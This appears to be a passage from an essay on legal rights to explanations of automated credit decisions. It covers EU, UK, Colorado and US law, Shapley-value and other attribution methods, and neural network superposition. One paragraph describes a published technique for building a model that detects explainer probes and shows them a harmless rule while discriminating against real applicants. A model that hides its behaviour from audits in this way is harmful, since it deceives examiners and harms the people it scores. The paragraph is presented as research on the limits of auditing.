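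But this trouble comes from the lack of a short, true description, not from a lack of separate parts. A rulebook with ten thousand unrelated rules, each stored in its own file, is fully modular, but nobody could summarise it concisely. The mixed-up network that computes 3x₁ + x₂ has a one-line summary: income counts three times as much as savings. The judgment presupposes that the system's behaviour has a short, true description, but not that the system is modular, so it doesn't support premise 3.

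CK may not be able to check the explanation herself. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be detailed enough for her to verify that the decision was based on it. The Court of Justice answered only that she was entitled to an explanation of what the company actually did. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that generally refused access whenever a trade secret was involved was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

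An authority can demand all the information it needs for its work, so it could plausibly insist that the neural network be run on altered applications, which would quickly expose a false account. Courts reviewing an official's reasons rarely have a comparable test. But the shopkeeper has to trust the authority to use this test, and the authority has to employ someone who knows how.

### Scores that someone else uses

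The right to an explanation depends on a decision being based solely on automated processing. Credit agencies used to argue that they only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. But lenders often didn't know how the agencies had calculated the scores.

The Court of Justice rejected this argument in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a score to a lender that then refused a woman a loan. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it outlined the method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. Richard de la Tour summarises the judgment as holding that calculating a score for someone's ability to pay is itself an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, carry out or end a contract with that person. The judges were worried about a gap in protection, since otherwise the person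 could seek an explanation only from the lender, which did not have one.

This gives "decision" a different meaning from the one in *Pintarich*, where the Australian judges looked for a conclusion that someone had reached by thinking. Under *SCHUFA*, a number can be a decision if enough depends on it. So the bank cannot escape Article 22 just by having an officer sign each refusal, at least if the officer nearly always follows the score. It is unclear how strongly the officer must rely on the score for Article 22 to apply. If the officer overrules it in one case in five, the bank might fall outside the rule, and the shopkeeper would have no way of knowing how often that happens.

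When the bank buys its scores from an agency, the ruling also divides the explanation between them. The agency can explain why the score was low, but it does not know what threshold the bank applies or whether the bank considered anything else. An account of the procedure "actually applied" to the shopkeeper might then require a letter from each organisation about its own part in the decision.

### The AI Act's right, and when it starts

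The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision is not fully automated. Article 86 covers decisions that an organisation takes on the basis of output from most of the "high-risk" systems listed in the Act's Annex III. These include systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). A person can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanations must cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

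The right in Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. It therefore matters most where a human really decides but consults a system first, a situation that Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, has published an argument that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it remains secondary to the GDPR right. The European consumer organisation BEUC is more hopeful, and insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

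Article 86, as worded, requires less information about the system than *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* does. A bank that knows nothing about its network's hidden layers can still describe the network's role: it produced a score, the score was below the threshold, and the officer saw no ground for an exception. The "main elements of the decision" could mean more than this, and if courts follow BEUC, they will want to know what made the score low. Even then, nothing suggests that each element of the decision must match an element of the network.

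The Act's documentation rules come closer to requiring an account of how the system works internally. A company that puts a high-risk system on the market must prepare technical documentation for the authorities, and Annex IV lists the contents. Point 2 includes the "general logic" of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices, what the system is meant to optimise, and "the relevance of the different parameters". It also requires an assessment of the technical measures that help users interpret the outputs.

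Annex IV requires the documentation to describe how the software components build on or feed into each other. The bank's components could be a program that reads the application form, the network, and a program that compares the score with the threshold. The network counts as one component however tangled it is inside. The phrase "general logic" is vaguer. The provider could describe the training data, the training goal and the facts that influence the score most, or it could try to trace circuits inside the network. The text does not specify which, so a regulator who wanted a description of the circuits would need another legal basis or a generous reading of this one.

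In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems but did not change the wording of Article 86 or Annex IV. The duty to prepare the documentation now starts on 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The reason given was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

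The amendment did not postpone Article 86, which formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, the date that the Austrian social affairs ministry had given consumers in a manual (Sozialministerium, 2025). But the article probably helps almost nobody yet, because the provision that makes the systems in Annex III "high-risk" does not apply until December 2027. Until then, a bank can argue that it has no high-risk system, though a claimant could answer that Article 86 refers to Annex III directly.

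Even if that answer succeeds, the Act's transitional rule exempts systems already on the market or in use before the high-risk rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A private lender that installs a scoring network in 2026 and leaves its design alone may therefore stay outside Article 86 for as long as it keeps the network. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the shopkeeper's development bank counts as a public authority, Article 86 will cover its network by that date at the latest. Until then she can use only the GDPR right, provided that the network effectively makes the decision.

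### Britain and Colorado

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but it replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, which took effect in February 2026, organisations may generally make significant automated decisions with no meaningful human involvement, though the limits are tighter where they use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must give people information about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The British version of Article 15 still entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved. British courts may consider *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* when interpreting this provision, but they do not have to follow the ruling.

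Colorado has moved further away from requiring reasons. Its 2024 AI law would have required organisations to tell people the "principal reason or reasons" for a harmful decision in which a high-risk system played a substantial part. That law never took effect, and the governor signed its replacement on 14 May 2026. According to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the new law starts on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it.

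The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, insurance, housing and public benefits. It applies when an automated system's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Within thirty days of a harmful decision, the organisation must describe in plain language what it decided and what role the system played. It must also tell the person how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data the system used. The person can ask to correct wrong data, and can ask for a human to reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable".

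The bill keeps the phrase "principal factors" in its rule on human review, which requires that the person reconsidering the decision have enough information to understand the principal factors the system used to generate its output. The bill does not expressly entitle the rejected applicant to the same information, although the state's attorney general must write detailed rules on the content of the notices by the day the law takes effect. Lenders can use the notice that federal credit law already requires, which must contain specific reasons, if it also covers what Colorado requires.

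A duty to describe a system's role is easy to fulfil for a neural network, but it is much less useful to someone who wants to contest the decision. A letter telling the shopkeeper that "an automated credit model, version 4.2, contributed to this decision" could be accurate and still leave her with no idea what to dispute.

### Lawyers judge the explanations

The Court of Justice said that the main purpose of the explanation is to let people express their view and contest the decision. Whether the usual technical tools achieve this is partly an empirical question, so State and colleagues asked specialists in data protection law. They contacted about thirty, and nine completed a questionnaire. They also held six interviews of about half an hour each.

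The experts played a bank's in-house legal adviser. The bank used a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict which customers were a high credit risk. The researchers had trained it on real German credit data, and it was right about 81.5 per cent of the time. Each expert assessed explanations of two refusals, one where the model had correctly classed the customer as high-risk and one where it had wrongly done so.

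The explanations came from three widely used methods. SHAP gives each input a positive or negative share of the model's score. The experts saw these shares averaged over many customers ("global") or for the individual customer ("local"). DiCE shows similar customers whom the model would have accepted, which is close to what the Court later suggested in CK's case. LORE gives one rule that fits the refusal and another that would have led to acceptance. Every expert saw the global SHAP chart and two of the other three explanations (local SHAP, DiCE and LORE).

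| Explanation | Experts who judged it | Enough to contest the decision? | Enough to check that it was lawful and fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, global | 9 | No | No |
| SHAP, local | 8 | Evenly divided | No |
| DiCE | 6 | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| LORE | 4 | Half said no, half were unsure | Opinions varied |

With so few participants, the differences between the methods mean little. Their general dissatisfaction is more informative, because they were experts in the relevant law and many still struggled. One called the local SHAP chart "too difficult for me". Another could not see how a customer would "build up a coherent argument" from the global one. They mostly preferred explanations of the individual case and wanted ordinary text along with the charts. Whether the model had been right about the customer made no noticeable difference to their answers.

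State and colleagues assumed, rather than tested, that the explanations were true to the model. They also assumed that the bank was not trying to mislead anyone. The model was a random forest, not a neural network. A random forest consists of separate trees, and anyone can read a single tree, although hundreds together are too much to follow. The experts' complaints therefore cannot be due to a lack of separate internal parts, which is the sceptic's worry about neural networks. The complaints would presumably apply just as much to a truthful explanation of a neural network in the same format.

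The comments on DiCE are the most relevant to the Court's suggestion about varied data. One expert thought such an explanation was "great to make a customer happy", since people learn from it what to improve before they apply again, but found it hard to imagine how it would help anyone assess the risk of discrimination. If the bank tells the shopkeeper that a guarantor would have changed the result, she knows what to do next, but not whether the bank was entitled to refuse her without one.

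In the interviews, two experts argued strongly that the bank should explain how the model reached its result and also justify the decision by showing that it respected the law. One pointed out that the technical explanations contain hardly any of the arguments a customer would want to make. No method for analysing the model could supply the justification by itself, because a list of the facts that affected the score does not include the rule that allows a bank to consider them. The bank has to add that rule and show that the network's behaviour in the shopkeeper's case is consistent with it.

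## Do credit denial notices assume separable factors, and can feature attribution supply them?

American credit law requires a lender that refuses credit to give its principal reasons, a short list of factors that counted against the applicant, such as her income or a missed payment. The lender does not have to justify the decision. Of all the duties to give reasons, this one comes closest to matching premise 2 of the sceptical argument, which holds that legal reasons must attribute the outcome to separate considerations.

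### What the notice must contain

The duty comes from a 1976 amendment to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex, marital status and other characteristics. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) finds two purposes behind it. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain themselves. It also wanted refused applicants to learn where they fell short, so they could improve their applications or correct errors in their records.

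Regulation B puts the duty into practice. It covers commercial as well as personal credit, so it would cover the shopkeeper's loan if her bank were American. The lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell her its decision. If it denies the loan, it must send her what lawyers call an adverse action notice, which either states its specific reasons or tells her that she can ask for them.

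The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gives the details in official comments, which appear in the Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*. A lender that follows them in good faith is safe from civil liability. Under comment 9(b)(2)-2, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Under comment 9(b)(2)-3, the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Under comment 9(b)(2)-4, a lender that uses a scoring system may list only factors that the system scored. It must include every principal reason, even if the applicant will not see what that reason, such as the age of her car, has to do with repaying a loan. No comment fixes the number of reasons, though the CFPB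 thinks that more than four are unlikely to help.

Premise 1 clearly holds here. When a person decides, the reasons must relate to factors in the record that the person actually reviewed. The loan officer who refused the shopkeeper never calculated her repayment ratio, so a notice citing it would break the rule, even if the ratio was a good reason to refuse her. The bank would have to disclose the missed payment, but not that a guarantor would have changed the result.

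Under another comment, when a scoring system and an officer decide in stages, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. This requirement presupposes separate parts, but they are parts of the bank's procedure, and one of them can contain a whole neural network.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with notices about decisions by complex algorithms. According to Shanklin and colleagues' summary, the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to these decisions. The bureau withdrew this circular and a later one on adverse action notices on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. Its Federal Register announcement (2025) gave the same reasons for every withdrawal: guidance should reduce compliance burdens, the bureau was cutting back enforcement, and nobody needed to rely on non-binding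 documents. The bureau described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

The CFPB then amended Regulation B, with effect from 21 July 2026. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a practice no longer counts as discriminatory merely because of its effects on a protected group, the ban on discouraging applicants is narrower, and special-purpose credit programmes face new restrictions. The rule left the notice duty and the comments on it in place. Treating applicants differently because of race or sex, the kind of discrimination the notices mainly target, also remains illegal.

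It is less certain how closely anyone will check the notices. In November, the advocacy group Better Markets complained that the AI framework issued by the supervisor of national banks does not address refusals without a clear reason (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). The legal duty does not depend on that framework, but supervisors' interest in the duty probably affects how carefully banks comply.

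### Why scorecards fit the rule

Comment 9(b)(2)-5 allows various methods for selecting the principal reasons and describes two. Both select the factors on which the applicant's score falls furthest below the average for that factor. The first uses the average among applicants at or slightly above the pass mark, and the second uses the average among all applicants.

A traditional scorecard supplies these numbers. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes how one is built. Lenders sort each characteristic into categories and give each category a weight of evidence, which measures how common it is among defaulters relative to non-defaulters. If 30 per cent of past defaulters and 10 per cent of other borrowers had a recent missed payment, that category's weight of evidence is ln 3, or about 1.1. A regression then determines how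 much each characteristic counts, and the lender converts the results into points and adds up each applicant's points to get her total.

Suppose the shopkeeper's bank uses a scorecard with three factors.

| Factor | Her points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 45 | 25 | 32 | 12 |
| Payment history | 30 | 40 | 10 | 46 | 16 |
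| Time in business | 15 | 18 | 3 | 16 | 1 |
| Total | 65 | 103 | 38 | 94 | 29 |

Because the score is a sum of points, the applicant's total shortfall is the sum of the shortfalls on each factor. Compared with applicants near the pass mark, income accounts for 25 of the 38 missing points and is the leading reason, followed by payment history. Compared with all applicants, payment history is the leading reason. So even a perfectly additive score does not determine a single leading reason until the lender chooses whom to compare the applicant with, and the CFPB accepts either comparison.

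Sudjianto and Burakov point out that on a scorecard, someone using 85 per cent of her credit limit gets the same weight of evidence for it whether her file covers fifteen clean years or two years with recent missed payments. A more flexible model such as a neural network, which has no table of points, can treat the two cases differently, and this is much of its appeal to lenders. But the applicant then has no single "score on utilisation" to compare with anyone's average.

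The comment also accepts any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the two sample methods. This is little help to a lender that uses a neural network, because there are no sample results to compare. The CFPB's examples assume additivity, but the text does not require it or make other methods unlawful. A lender that uses a network must give accurate principal reasons like any other lender, but it cannot point to a worked method that the CFPB has approved, and its protection from liability is probably weaker.

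On premise 2, Regulation B requires more than naming the considerations that mattered, but less than giving each one a share of the result. The lender has to rank the factors well enough to tell the principal ones from the rest, but it need not put a number on any of them.

### Dividing up a score that does not add up

Feature attribution methods assign a number to each factor for any model, additive or not. The best known uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's gains among its members. SHAP builds on the Shapley value and produced some of the charts that the data protection lawyers found hard to use.

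The calculation compares a refused applicant with a reference case, such as an approved applicant. Let v(S) be the model's score for a mixed application that has the refused applicant's values for the factors in a set S and the reference values for all the others. If S is empty, this is the reference case's score, and if S contains every factor, it is the refused applicant's. If we switch the factors one at a time from the reference values to the refused applicant's, the changes in score add up to the whole gap between the two scores, whatever the order. But if factors interact, the change at each step depends on which factors have already been switched. A factor's Shapley value is the average change in score from switching it, taken over all possible orders.

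When factor j switches, the score depends only on which factors switched before it, not on their order. If those factors form the set S, there are |S|! ways to arrange them and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange the factors that come after j. Out of n! orders in total, this gives

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain j.

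Credit models often work in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of default (the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment), so a higher score is worse. Suppose a short credit history and high utilisation add 4 to the log-odds only when they occur together, multiplying the odds of default by about 55. If we introduce the two factors one at a time, the first adds nothing and the second adds 4. Averaging over the two orders gives each factor 2.

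Shapley proved that only this division meets four conditions: the shares add up to the whole gap; two factors that always have the same effect get the same share; a factor that never changes anything gets zero; and if a score is the sum of two others, each factor's share is the sum of its shares in those two. These conditions are attractive for dividing money, but it is less clear that a credit notice should meet them.

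On a scorecard, switching a factor changes the total by the same number of points whatever the order, so its Shapley value is the applicant's shortfall on that factor. If the bank averages over reference applicants near the pass mark, it gets 25, 10 and 3 again. Shapley values therefore extend the CFPB's first sample method to models that are not additive, which is a fair argument for using them.

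The calculation uses only the model's scores for different applications, so the network doesn't need separable parts. The shares add up for one applicant and one reference case, but we can't tell from them what would happen if only some of the factors changed.

### Compared with whom?

In 2022, Nair and colleagues at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure of this kind for adverse action notices, and the bank later applied for a patent. Their procedure groups related inputs into factors that a letter can name, computes the Shapley value of each factor against an approved profile, and reports the factors with the largest values. In their example, the approved profile is at the favourable 75th percentile on every input.

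Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference case closer to the pass mark. The notice has to explain why the bank refused the applicant rather than approving her, and the CFPB's first sample method uses applicants who only just passed. An applicant who wants to qualify next time also needs to know how she differs from someone who barely qualified, and a comparison with an excellent customer might lead her to try to improve the wrong thing.

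Even so, the main reason for a denial can depend on the comparison group. In a simulation of credit records, Sudjianto and Burakov looked at an applicant who had a recent serious missed payment and was using 53 per cent of their available credit. When they compared this applicant with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, the missed payment accounted for the largest part of the gap. They then compared the applicant with people who had narrowly passed despite more similar payment histories. This group used 27 per cent of their credit on average, and revolving credit became the leading factor, although neither the model nor the applicant's record had changed. Both comparisons seem sensible, because the first shows how the applicant differs from typical borrowers who qualify and the second shows how people with similar problems manage to qualify.

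The mixed applications can also describe people who could not exist. Utilisation is the balance divided by the credit limit, so switching it alone produces a record whose figures contradict each other, and the model's score for that record may mean little. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore switch balance, limit and utilisation together. Other versions of the Shapley value fill in the missing factors with values typical of people who otherwise resemble the applicant, and can give different numbers.

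Sudjianto and Burakov also separate a factor's effect on the score from the evidence it provides about default. Suppose an applicant's record without card balances implies a 10 per cent chance of default, and adding the balances raises it to 20 per cent. The odds of default then rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25. If the payment history already reveals the same trouble, the balances may add much less than this, yet they may still have a large effect on the model's score. The notice has to report what the model scored, so in that case it should list the balances, just as it would list the age of the car.

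### A notice that omits the best correction

Shanklin and colleagues use a small example to show that averaging can hide which single correction would lower the log-odds most. As before, a short credit history and high utilisation add 4 to the log-odds together but nothing separately. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. The Shapley values are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, which add up to the full gap of 9.5. A notice with two reasons would list the missed payments and the inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the utilisation alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice.

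This could decide whether the applicant gets the loan. Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose score is more than 6 above the reference case. Correcting the missed payments brings the applicant down from 9.5 to 6.5, and correcting the inquiries brings her to 7, so neither is enough alone. Correcting the utilisation brings her to 5.5, so the bank approves her. If the utilisation figure was a credit bureau's mistake, she could have got the loan by having it fixed, but the notice gave her no reason to check it.

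A notice listing all four factors would solve the problem here, and the rule against leaving out a principal reason may require it. But a real model can have dozens of factors, and the same problem can then arise between the fourth-ranked factor and the fifth.

The bank could instead rank factors by the effect of correcting each one alone. This fails if *either* a short credit history or high utilisation is enough to trigger the penalty of 4. For an applicant with both, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor appears to have any effect. Courts have the same difficulty when a decision had two unlawful grounds and either would have been enough. The Shapley values here are again 2 and 2, so they don't distinguish an applicant who could remove the penalty by fixing one factor from an applicant who would have to fix both.

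### Three ways to measure faithfulness

Researchers have proposed many measures of how faithful an explanation is to a model's behaviour. Shanklin and colleagues analyse eight, and three are enough to show the difficulty.

Infidelity, a measure by Yeh and colleagues, treats attributions as predictions. The tester changes the inputs in various ways, predicts the effect on the score from the attributions, and averages the squared errors. If φ is the list of attributions and I is the change in the inputs,

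infidelity = average of ( φ·I − [ f(x) − f(x − I) ] )².

DeYoung and colleagues developed the other two measures, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, for text classifiers, where the tester deletes words. In a credit model, the tester can set factors to their reference values instead. To measure sufficiency, the tester keeps the factors named in the explanation and resets all the others. If the score hardly falls, the named factors were nearly enough to produce it. To measure comprehensiveness, the tester resets the named factors and keeps the others. If the score falls a lot, it depended on the named factors.

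Applied to the original four-factor example, these measures favour different notices.

| Factors named | Fall when all other factors are reset (small is good) | Fall when the named factors are reset (large is good) | Fall when each named factor is reset alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, inquiries | 4 | 5.5 | 3 and 2.5 |
| Credit history, utilisation | 5.5 | 4 | 4 and 4 |
| Missed payments, utilisation | 6.5 | 7 | 3 and 4 |

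Missed payments and inquiries are the pair that scores best on sufficiency, and the Shapley notice lists the same pair, but missed payments and utilisation score best on comprehensiveness. Infidelity scores lists of numbers. If the tester changes one factor at a time, the perfect list is 4, 4, 3 and 2.5, with credit history and utilisation as the top two. The Shapley values have an infidelity of 2 because they are wrong by 2 for two of the four factors.

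Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can happen even in a model where a factor's presence never lowers the score. They don't conclude that two of the measures must be wrong. A list of two factors could mean that the score depended on them or that they would have been enough without the rest, and the list alone doesn't show which. Regulation B leaves the same ambiguity because the comments never define "principal".

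All three measures use only the model's inputs and scores. Shanklin and colleagues mention a rival view on which an explanation is faithful only if what it describes is part of the model's internal computation. Testing for that kind of faithfulness requires evidence from inside the network, which none of these measures provides.

### Other methods, and some impossibility theorems

Shapley values are one of several attribution methods. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an application and fits a simple additive formula to the model's scores for them, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. Gradient methods measure how fast the score changes as each input changes slightly. Integrated gradients averages each input's rate along a straight path from the reference case to the applicant, then multiplies that average by the difference between the applicant's value and the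 reference value.

Integrated gradients also divide the whole gap exactly, but not always in the same way as Shapley values. Let h and u measure credit history and utilisation, each running from 0 at the reference case to 1 at the applicant, and let their joint effect be 4hu². The two factors still add 4 together and nothing alone, so their Shapley values are still 2 and 2. Along the path, where h = u = t, the score changes at a rate of 4t² for history and 8t² for utilisation. Integrated gradients average these rates over the path, which gives 4/3 to history and 8/3 to utilisation. Utilisation, at about 2.67, now ranks above the inquiries at 2.5, so the two-reason notice changes.

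Krishna, Han and colleagues (2024) found in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that popular explanation methods often give conflicting results on real data as well. Most of the data scientists they interviewed had no principled way to choose between the results.

Better methods cannot remove the problem entirely. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) studied methods, such as Shapley values and integrated gradients, whose attributions combine linearly across models and add up to the whole gap between the applicant's score and the baseline score. They proved that for a rich enough class of models, including neural networks, such attributions can fail to improve on random guessing about how the model behaves near the applicant's actual values.

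A model with one factor shows why. Suppose the score depends only on utilisation and is 3 higher at the applicant's 60 per cent than at the reference case's 10 per cent. The attribution must be 3 however the score varies between those two points, because no other factor can share the gap. If the score rises steadily with utilisation, cutting utilisation to 50 per cent helps the applicant. If it peaks at 50 per cent and then falls slightly, the same cut makes things worse.

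This theorem concerns the worst case. A scorecard's attributions are exact, and a lender can rule out the model with the peak by preventing its model from rewarding higher utilisation. That constraint still allows a model whose score is flat between 50 and 60 per cent utilisation, where the cut would not change the score.

People want feature attributions to point to changes that would reverse a decision, and to be similar for similar applicants. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2023) proves that no method can guarantee both. Suppose a bank approves small loans under one scheme and large loans under another, but refuses a narrow range of amounts in between. An applicant near the bottom of the range should ask for less, and one near the top should ask for more, so a useful attribution for the loan amount needs opposite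 signs in the two cases. If the attribution changes smoothly between them, it must be zero somewhere in the range. An applicant at that point would be told that the amount did not matter, although changing it would have got her the loan.

### When the bank picks the method

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this ambiguity is especially harmful when the explainer and the recipient have opposed interests. A bank may prefer reasons that attract few complaints, and it usually chooses the method, reference case and grouping of factors itself.

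In the four-factor example, the bank can choose among several notices without inventing anything. Calculating a Shapley value for each factor separately gives missed payments and inquiries as the reasons. Using integrated gradients can make utilisation one of the reasons. If the bank combines credit history and utilisation into one factor called "credit profile", that factor receives the full 4 and ranks first. Grouping can be legitimate, as with balance, limit and utilisation, but it can also make a reason too vague to count as specific.

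The bank could also retrain its model and choose among almost equally accurate versions partly for the reasons they would lead it to give. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 models on the records of 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan, changing only the random seed. The models all scored between 77.4 and 78.1 per cent on a standard measure of how well they told future defaulters from other customers, where 50 per cent is chance. But how consistently SHAP ranked a variable across the models depended on the variable's importance. These rankings covered whole datasets, so they don't show how often an individual's reasons would change. A change in ranking also doesn't mean that SHAP described any of the models wrongly, since the models themselves differed.

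A dishonest bank could go further and design its model to mislead these methods. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed how in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. Both methods test a model on artificial records, so they built a classifier that recognised such records and applied a harmless rule to them, while applying a discriminatory rule to real people. The explanations then pointed to the harmless factor. A lender that did this would break the law both by discriminating and by giving a false reason. An examiner with access to the system could probably detect it by changing only the applicant's sex on real applications, but someone who saw only the notices could not.

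### What a stated purpose settles

Specifying what the notice is for and whom it compares the applicant with removes much of this freedom. Bilodeau and colleagues draw a similar lesson from their theorems, that one should define the task precisely and then run the model as many times as the task requires.

If the purpose is to help people find errors worth correcting, the bank can reset each factor alone, then each pair, and report the smallest corrections that would reverse the refusal, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. With the threshold of 6, the bank would tell the applicant to check her credit history or her utilisation. In the version where either factor triggers the penalty, no single correction is enough, so the bank would report the two pairs that would work, credit history with utilisation and missed payments with inquiries.

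A notice meant to expose discrimination needs a different list of factors. A factor can weigh heavily against an applicant even if correcting it would not reverse the decision, or if she could never change it. A bank that reported only the easiest corrections might leave out the factor that would make her suspect discrimination. Shanklin and colleagues think the law's purposes justify a reference case near the pass mark, but they leave open how a notice should treat interacting factors. They seem right to leave this open, since the Act's two purposes can favour different lists.

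For credit law, then, premise 2 holds only in its weaker sense. A lender has to identify individual factors and decide which were principal, but the law does not require shares that add up. A non-additive network can still have accurate rankings of its factors, but it has several, and Regulation B does not specify which one to use.

A regulator could reduce opportunities for abuse without deciding which ranking is best. It could require each lender to choose its reference group, grouping of factors and method before using a model, and to use the same ones for every refusal. The lender might still choose a method that suited it overall, but it could no longer tailor the reasons to the applicant. The CFPB's worked examples cover only scores that add up factor by factor, and it now issues guidance only when it is necessary and would reduce lenders' burden. A worked example for a model with interactions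 might meet that test, because lenders would know which method protected them from liability.

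## Are neural networks modular?

The fourth premise of the sceptical argument is that neural networks lack separable parts. This premise matters most when a network has inferred a forbidden consideration, such as an applicant's country of birth, and someone has to erase it without changing anything else.

The traditional evidence that neural networks are not modular is that individual units, or neurons, rarely perform a single function. This is often true, but it supports a much weaker conclusion.

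### Why one neuron has several jobs

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features of the input. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two causes, one of which is rotation. In the earlier network that computed 3x₁ + x₂, for example, the hidden units mixed income and savings, but the directions for the two facts stayed at right angles.

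The other cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A layer with two units has room for only two directions at right angles, so a third feature must overlap with at least one of them. The layer can still represent all three if each is rarely active.

Suppose two units in the bank's network have to carry three rare facts about an applicant: a past bankruptcy, a court judgment for debt, and a frozen account. Let f₁, f₂ and f₃ be 1 if the fact is present and 0 if it is absent, and let the three directions lie 120 degrees apart:

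w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃

To read a fact, the next layer multiplies each coordinate of h by the matching coordinate of that fact's direction, adds the products, and replaces a negative sum with zero. The sum is 1 when a direction is multiplied by itself and −1/2 when it is multiplied by either of the others.

| Facts present | Activations h | Readings for bankruptcy, judgment, frozen account |
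|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| Bankruptcy and judgment | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

The cut-off at zero removes the overlap when only one fact is present. When two are present, each reading is half what it should be, and an applicant with all three gets the same readings as an applicant with none. But if each fact appears independently in one application in a hundred, two or more appear together in only about three applications in ten thousand. Training may well lead to this arrangement despite the error, because it lets the network represent a third fact. Researchers found the same arrangement in small networks they had trained to study superposition.

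Superposition causes more trouble for ablation than rotation does. No rotation or other linear map can give three facts separate axes in a plane, so erasing one fact can weaken another. If an engineer erases the bankruptcy direction by setting the first coordinate of h to zero, an applicant who has only a court judgment goes from (−1/2, √3/2) to (0, √3/2), and the reading for her judgment falls from 1 to 3/4. In a layer with thousands of dimensions, a great many directions can be almost at right angles, so erasing one barely disturbs any other, though many small disturbances can add up. Simon's near decomposability allowed for such leakage, as long as it stayed below a small bound.

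Storing features in superposition is also different from computing in superposition. Researchers can build networks by hand that compute more functions than they have neurons, but it is less clear that training produces such networks. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) re-examined a small trained model that seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. The model had done better than a network that computes 50 of the functions and ignores the rest, but this advantage disappeared when they removed a mixture of the inputs that had accidentally been included in the training targets.

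### Finding the directions with sparse autoencoders

We chose the three directions in the example, but nobody knows the directions in a trained network. The most popular way to look for them is to train a second, simpler network called a sparse autoencoder.

The engineers run the original network on many inputs and record the activations h of one layer. They then fit two formulas:

z = max(0, Uh + b)

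ĥ = Dz + c

The matrix U turns h into a much longer list of numbers z, called latents. The matrix D turns the latents back into an approximate copy of the activations, ĥ. Each column of D is a direction in the original layer, and the matching latent gives the amount of that direction in h. The fitting procedure adjusts U, b, D and c to minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …).

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, which favours using few latents for any one input, and λ sets its strength. Without the penalty, a list of latents longer than h could reproduce h in countless ways, most of them meaningless. The columns of D have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the latents and stretching the columns, without using fewer latents. Newer designs control sparsity differently, for example by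 keeping only a fixed number of the largest latents. After training, a person or a language model looks at the inputs on which each latent is large and writes a description of it.

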